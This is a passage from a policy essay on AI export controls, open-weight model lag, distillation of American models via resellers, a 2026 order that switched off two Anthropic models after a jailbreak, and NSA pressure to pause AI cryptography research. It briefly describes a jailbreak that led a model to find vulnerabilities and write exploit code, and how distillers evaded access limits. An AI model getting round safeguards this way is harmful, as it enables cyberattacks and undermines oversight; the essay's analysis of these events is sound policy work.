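| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot, a Chinese company, released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. It scored 337 on the index, compared with 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323. Raschka points out that the companies may have had private models at these levels earlier, in which case open-weight models are further behind the laboratories' private models than behind the products on sale.

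Other measurements show a somewhat longer lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. That length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means closed models could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. For open-weight models it doubled every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. That is doubtful, because developers who learn partly by imitating the leader may find it harder to overtake.

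The lag is longer for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A government that fears cyberattacks should plan with Barry's figure, since a general index can hide a model's weakness at hacking. Even so, half a year gives a country little time to repair the software its hospitals and power companies use.

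### Learning from a model's answers

A company can distil a hosted model without access to its weights by training another model on its answers. The company needs a fairly good model to start with and enough chips to train it, but it avoids much of the work of discovering how to get good answers. The Stanford group did this on a small scale in 2023, when it trained LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model.

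In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Distilling a model means training another model on its outputs. According to the agencies' report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies had collected billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since late 2024. American AI companies do not offer their models in China, so the Chinese companies used resellers known as transfer stations, which hide where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When one route closed, their software switched automatically to another.

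Some details in the advisory cannot be right. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out later in 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 that January. The agencies also describe distillation as the core of the companies' development rather than a supplement. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so billions of distilled tokens can supply only a small part of the text. That part may be the most valuable, because it can teach a model to reason and use tools, but the model still needs the rest.

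Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could weaken chip controls, because it gives a company abilities that would otherwise take more computing power to develop. Companies would still need chips, however. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Open-weight models would then have longer to fall behind between releases.

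The agencies recommend that AI companies look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they are allowed, share information with other companies, and subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers. In October, according to Zhou, Anthropic reported new defences, including one that keeps users from editing the earlier part of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning. A government could also require companies to check who their customers are, or punish the resellers. None of this will stop every attempt. But a distiller has to come back for each new model, so a late defence still protects the next one, whereas no defence can protect a model that has already leaked.

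### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The American government wrote a rule restricting the export of closed model weights but never enforced it. The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. Published weights were exempt. Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were also exempt, evidently because the rule's drafters saw no point in guarding a model if foreigners could download a better one.

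The rule would have kept a company from placing the weights of its best models on servers in many countries without permission. It would have done less against theft, because thieves would ignore the licence requirement and the companies already wanted to keep their weights secret. The threshold would also have become outdated. According to Anthropic's account, which Kaplan published in December 2026, most of that year's Claude models fell below it, so the rule would not have covered their weights.

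On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and reports that it also said the rule would have burdened companies. Officials adopted a policy of not enforcing it. Thirteen months later, the same department wanted to restrict an AI model. Its control list had no entry for model weights, as the Harvard Law Review noted, so the department used a letter instead.

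### The order of 12 June 2026

Nobody could have sent such a letter about PGP, because each user had a copy of the program on a personal computer, and it would have kept working even if Zimmermann had gone to prison. Someone who uses a hosted model has only an account, and every answer comes from servers the company controls.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners who used it to find and repair security flaws. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting past safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify some software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting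 AI Down*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury secretary about the findings. An administration official told reporters that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release and that Anthropic had not done so, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary. "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license," he wrote, according to a copy obtained by Bloomberg (2026). The requirement applied to any export of the two models, including deemed exports to foreign nationals inside the United States, even Anthropic's own foreign staff. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick feared military-intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and that he threatened criminal and civil penalties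 (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Stephen Walker's company had a similar problem in 1993, when it could not detect a foreigner who used an American computer account to download its mail program. Walker's company could at best have stopped offering new copies, while Anthropic could stop its models from answering anyone.

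Anthropic announced the shutdown that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law, but thought this order did not meet that standard. It argued that no company could release a new model if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

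The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but some outsiders agreed with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Four members of Congress (2026), from both parties, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether open-weight models that anyone could still use had the same abilities, and what technical tests the department had relied on. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export office, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

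The government's power to issue the order was also in doubt. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 indicating that using software over a network is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. No court settled the question before the order ended.

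### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He attached a list of these organisations and allowed their foreign employees to use the model too. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access, according to Mayer Brown. Fable 5, the model with more safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone.

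On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). In his letter he wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

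By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. The new classifier also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

Anthropic had meanwhile tried the jailbreak tasks on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had a stake in the results, but other people could test these models for themselves. The results suggest that the order did little to prevent the particular behaviour in Amazon's report. It may still have been reasonable to worry about the rest of what the underlying model could do, since Anthropic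 itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model.

### Whether the order could have lasted

Alan Rozenshtein described the episode as "a global kill switch". He observed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary users. Lutnick's broader order affected all of them within hours. In the 1990s, by contrast, the State Department could not decide how to answer MIT Press about a book while PGP kept spreading.

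The order worked so fast because Anthropic held the model, had a great deal to lose and chose to obey. It had confidentially filed to go public, and its executives could hardly ignore a threat of criminal penalties. Officials also had influence over its main American rival, OpenAI, but not over Moonshot or Z.ai. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, at the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

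Other writers concluded that such a control cannot hold. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody compared the control directly with the Crypto Wars. He argued that the government gave way because GPT-5.5 and other models offered similar abilities, much as it had once failed to contain published mathematics. He wrote that chips are heavy and come from a few factories, whereas a trained model is a file that someone can send in seconds. This description is fairly accurate for open-weight models, although they take longer than seconds to send. It does not fit Fable 5, because Anthropic had never sent its customers the file.

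*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) looked at how customers and competitors reacted. The day after the order, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which any business could download and run on its own hardware. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Qwen a day later, and a Japanese company advertised one as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote that none of this was coincidence. But nobody trains a large model overnight, so the order could only have affected the timing and advertising of GLM-5.2. They make a stronger point when they argue more broadly that a foreign business that has lost a service without warning has good reason to keep an alternative, even a somewhat worse one.

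The order's short life does not show that competition defeated it. On the first day, an official told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps for a few weeks. The order lasted eighteen days, about as long as he predicted. The government also got a new classifier and a set of promises before it lifted the order. It may have cared about complaints from business as well, but it publicly cited only the reduced risk.

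Eighteen days was also too short for open-weight developers to catch up. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and Raschka's figures imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published on 4 November, scores higher on the general index. If Lutnick had kept the order in force, foreigners could still have downloaded a better general-purpose model within five months. Barry's estimate is that an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would have arrived in December or January. Keeping the order might have delayed open-weight developers somewhat, since the NSA, CISA and FBI believe that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot could have collected that data only in the first three days after Fable 5's release or after 1 July, because the model was switched off in between.

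The order never tested whether the models could be kept from foreigners while Americans went on using them, which is what Lutnick had literally asked for. Anthropic cut off everyone, so resellers had no access to sell and foreign spies had no American accounts to borrow. A lasting control would need customer checks that the transfer stations could not easily evade, or it would have to cut off Americans too.

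## Whether research itself can be restricted

The encryption rules of the 1990s mostly covered finished programs. Anyone who wants to halt AGI has to act earlier, while researchers are still working out how to build it. The closer precedent is therefore the dispute that began soon after Diffie and Hellman published public-key encryption in 1976, when the NSA tried to keep university cryptographers from publishing their work.

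### The letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of the new research on cryptography. He warned that researchers might break the law on munitions exports if they published their papers or presented them to foreigners. Meyer worked for the NSA, but he wrote from his home address and did not mention his employer. The agency said he had acted on his own. Researchers who found out where he worked took the letter as a threat.

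Some researchers changed their plans. Two of Hellman's graduate students were due to present papers at a symposium at Cornell University that October, but a Stanford lawyer thought a professor could survive a prosecution better than a student, so Hellman gave the talks himself. At MIT, the inventors of RSA had promised copies of their paper to anyone who wrote in, but they delayed mailing them for some months while they took legal advice. The government prosecuted nobody, and the work became public.

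In 1978 the government tried another law, the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets it bar patent applicants from disclosing their inventions. That spring, secrecy orders went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and to Carl Nicolai and his partners, who had designed a voice scrambler. Anyone who disobeyed could go to prison for two years. Davida's university protested publicly, and the government lifted his order within a few months, but it didn't lift the Nicolai group's until the autumn. The act was a poor tool for controlling research because it applied only to people who applied for a patent, and most academics published their work without seeking one.

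The researchers took their complaints to the press and won considerable public support. The NSA had no law of its own to rely on. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, gave an unprecedented public speech. He said critics thought the government had too much power over private cryptography, but his own concern was "that the government has too little". According to Foley, the Justice Department had concluded by 1980 that the export rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications.

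### What voluntary review stopped

Inman had wanted a law requiring cryptographers to submit their papers before publication, but he settled for asking them to. A study group of academics, officials and people from industry recommended that authors send their drafts to the NSA, which could request changes but not require them. Davida, who had already received a secrecy order, was the only member who disagreed.

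By 1982 authors had submitted 25 papers, "without mishap" in Foley's words, and she mentions none that the agency blocked. The best-known case of the agency holding up a paper came in 1989. Ralph Merkle, one of the two students whose work Hellman had presented at Cornell, had designed new ciphers at Xerox, and the company submitted his paper for review. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. Someone gave a copy to John Gilmore, an activist who later helped found the cypherpunks, and he posted it to Usenet. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the following year.

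The review therefore gave the NSA early notice of new work but stopped very little of it. Because anyone abroad could read the papers, the agency could control only products.

### Nuclear secrets

Governments have restricted nuclear research far more tightly than encryption research. Under a 1946 American law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Such secrecy works best when the information is hard to rediscover, easy to recognise, and useless without large facilities.

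Nuclear weapons meet the last two conditions well. An official can easily see that a method of separating uranium isotopes is sensitive, and a country that learns the method still needs an enrichment plant. It is more doubtful that they meet the first. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and in about three years they had a credible design. They could not have built it, because they had no plutonium. Secrecy delayed other countries and made their programs more expensive, but the shortage of material probably did more to keep the number of nuclear powers small.

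### Published and unpublished AI methods

Much of the research behind today's AI is already public. No law can make it secret again, so a restriction could apply only to future discoveries. "Attention Is All You Need," published in 2017, introduced the transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all large language models. Copies of the paper are on thousands of computers, and recent textbooks explain the design.

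The leading companies already keep much of that to themselves. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in March 2023, did not give the model's size or explain how the company had trained it. Commercial secrecy delays competitors, but often not for long. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and published few details of the method. About four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model and a paper describing its method. DeepSeek may have had some help from the answers of OpenAI's models, if the American agencies are right about distillation. Employees also take their knowledge of methods with them when they leave, and California, where most of the American companies are based, does not let an employer stop its staff from joining a competitor.

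AI research does worse on the second condition. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer as a better way to translate between languages, and tested it on English, German and French. A censor looking for steps towards AGI in 2017 would have had no obvious reason to stop the paper. Similarly, a method that saves memory on a chip may matter more to the next frontier model than a paper about general intelligence.

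The third condition holds for now, since nobody can train a frontier model without thousands of chips. But many of the methods worth hiding reduce the number of chips needed. A stolen bomb design does not make uranium much easier to enrich, whereas a stolen training method can make the same model several times cheaper to train. If such methods leak, the third condition also weakens.

### Limits on publishing AI research

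A government could copy the arrangement of the early 1980s and ask authors to submit AI papers for review. It would receive many more papers than reviewers did then. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. Spending two hours on each would take about two dozen people a full year, which any large government could afford. Deciding which papers to object to would be harder than reading them.

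Compulsory review would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects research papers more strongly than any part of an AI system. The government could more easily restrict research by withholding funding. From 2014 to 2017, the American government paused funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, without censoring anyone. This approach would work on universities, but the companies that train frontier models do not depend on research grants.

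No American rule would apply to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes detailed accounts of its methods. If American universities had to stop publishing while Chinese companies continued, the main effect might be that Americans outside the large companies would know less. There is a better case for asking the American companies to guard what they already keep secret, since they are ahead and have their own reasons to agree.

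### The request to pause

In late 2026 the NSA went further than it had in the 1970s and asked for the research itself to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the agency that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

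The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team working closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency has not confirmed this. In a public notice on 2 December, it told the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers (NSA, 2026). It described the companies' discoveries as part of a significant threat and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later.

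On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement. Anthropic (2026) wrote that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

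Some AI companies may already have paused research on AI-powered cryptography. A Reuters story published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all done so at the agency's request. One of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not confirm a pause, but he said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about research into code-breaking.

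According to the same two people, the NSA is considering longer-lasting rules. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency would see any important finding first. That would help it warn the owners of vulnerable systems and also read foreign messages, which is its other job. Geo News reports that the agency has shown its proposals to the companies, but it is not known whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. The government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from seeing it.

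### The case against slowing down

The day before the companies' statement, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the theory of cryptography, argued against slowing such research. In her view, people trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so attacks found by AI are useful. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports telling the government first and withholding details while engineers repair the affected systems. It opposes slowing the discoveries themselves, because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers without such an interest have long held the same view.

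Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, repeated the futility claim of 1993 almost unchanged when he told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said.

The companies' experience partly supports it, since two of them found weaknesses independently. But both had unreleased models among the best in the world. Their discoveries suggest that a rival with an equally good model would find the same things, but reveal much less about a rival without one. By early December, Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the reported pause, and some estimates put Chinese models only about three months behind American ones. If those estimates also hold for cryptography, which nobody outside the companies and the agency can check, a long pause would use up most of the lead.

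An attack that breaks a cipher has to stay secret only until people have replaced the cipher, and Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. Once people have switched, publishing the attack would mainly endanger old recorded messages and systems whose owners had been slow to update. A method for building a dangerous AI would have to stay secret indefinitely, unless someone first worked out how to make the AI safe.

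Pausing research on one subject also has a practical weakness. The companies were testing general models that had become very good at mathematics, not systems built for code-breaking. The next models will probably be better still, even if nobody tries them on a cipher. A company can order its staff not to use a model for code-breaking, but someone who steals the model, or a customer who gets past its safeguards, could still do so.

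### A few companies instead of many academics

The NSA's position is nevertheless much stronger than it was in 1978. Cryptographers then worked at many universities and used little more than pencils and ordinary computers. Their careers depended on publishing, and their universities defended them. The agency could not have stopped the work without persuading each of them separately, and Davida alone embarrassed it considerably.

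Today a few companies control nearly all the most capable American models, so officials would have few people to contact. Employees at these companies already work under secrecy agreements, and executives can cancel a project quickly. The companies also have a lot to lose by refusing a government request, as Anthropic learned in June when the Commerce Department made it switch off two models. Xerox gave way for similar reasons in 1989, over a paper that an independent academic might well have published anyway.

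The companies can also extend a restriction to people the agency has never contacted. If a company makes its hosted model refuse to look for flaws in a cipher, a professor who relies on that model loses the help too. In 1978 nobody could restrict a mathematician's research through the tools he used. The professor could switch to an open-weight model, but it would be some months behind the hosted one and less likely to find anything new.

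The agency has also gained some formal power. An executive order lets its director decide when the government may share certain assessments of frontier models with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), which argues for keeping such findings open. Much of the government's other oversight happens in private. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approves of how it handled encryption. The academics of the 1970s won partly because they complained in public, whereas so far newspapers have reported the frustration inside the companies only through unnamed sources.

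Halting AGI this way would require companies to give up much more. Cryptography is a sideline for them, and they can pause it for a few months without losing many customers. Finding better training methods is their main business, and none of them is likely to stop while its rivals continue. A request would not be enough, so Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed ban on research into more efficient algorithms would have to be a law.

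Such a law might define the offense by intent, as murder law does, and forbid research intended to produce a machine more capable than people. That would be easy to apply to a company that advertises this goal, but much harder if the company described the same work as developing office software. The law could still slow the field without catching everyone, because most researchers want to publish, earn a good salary and tell their friends what they do, and a ban would take those things away from anyone working openly on AGI. It would have far less effect on a government that wanted the machine for itself and could pay its scientists to work in secret.
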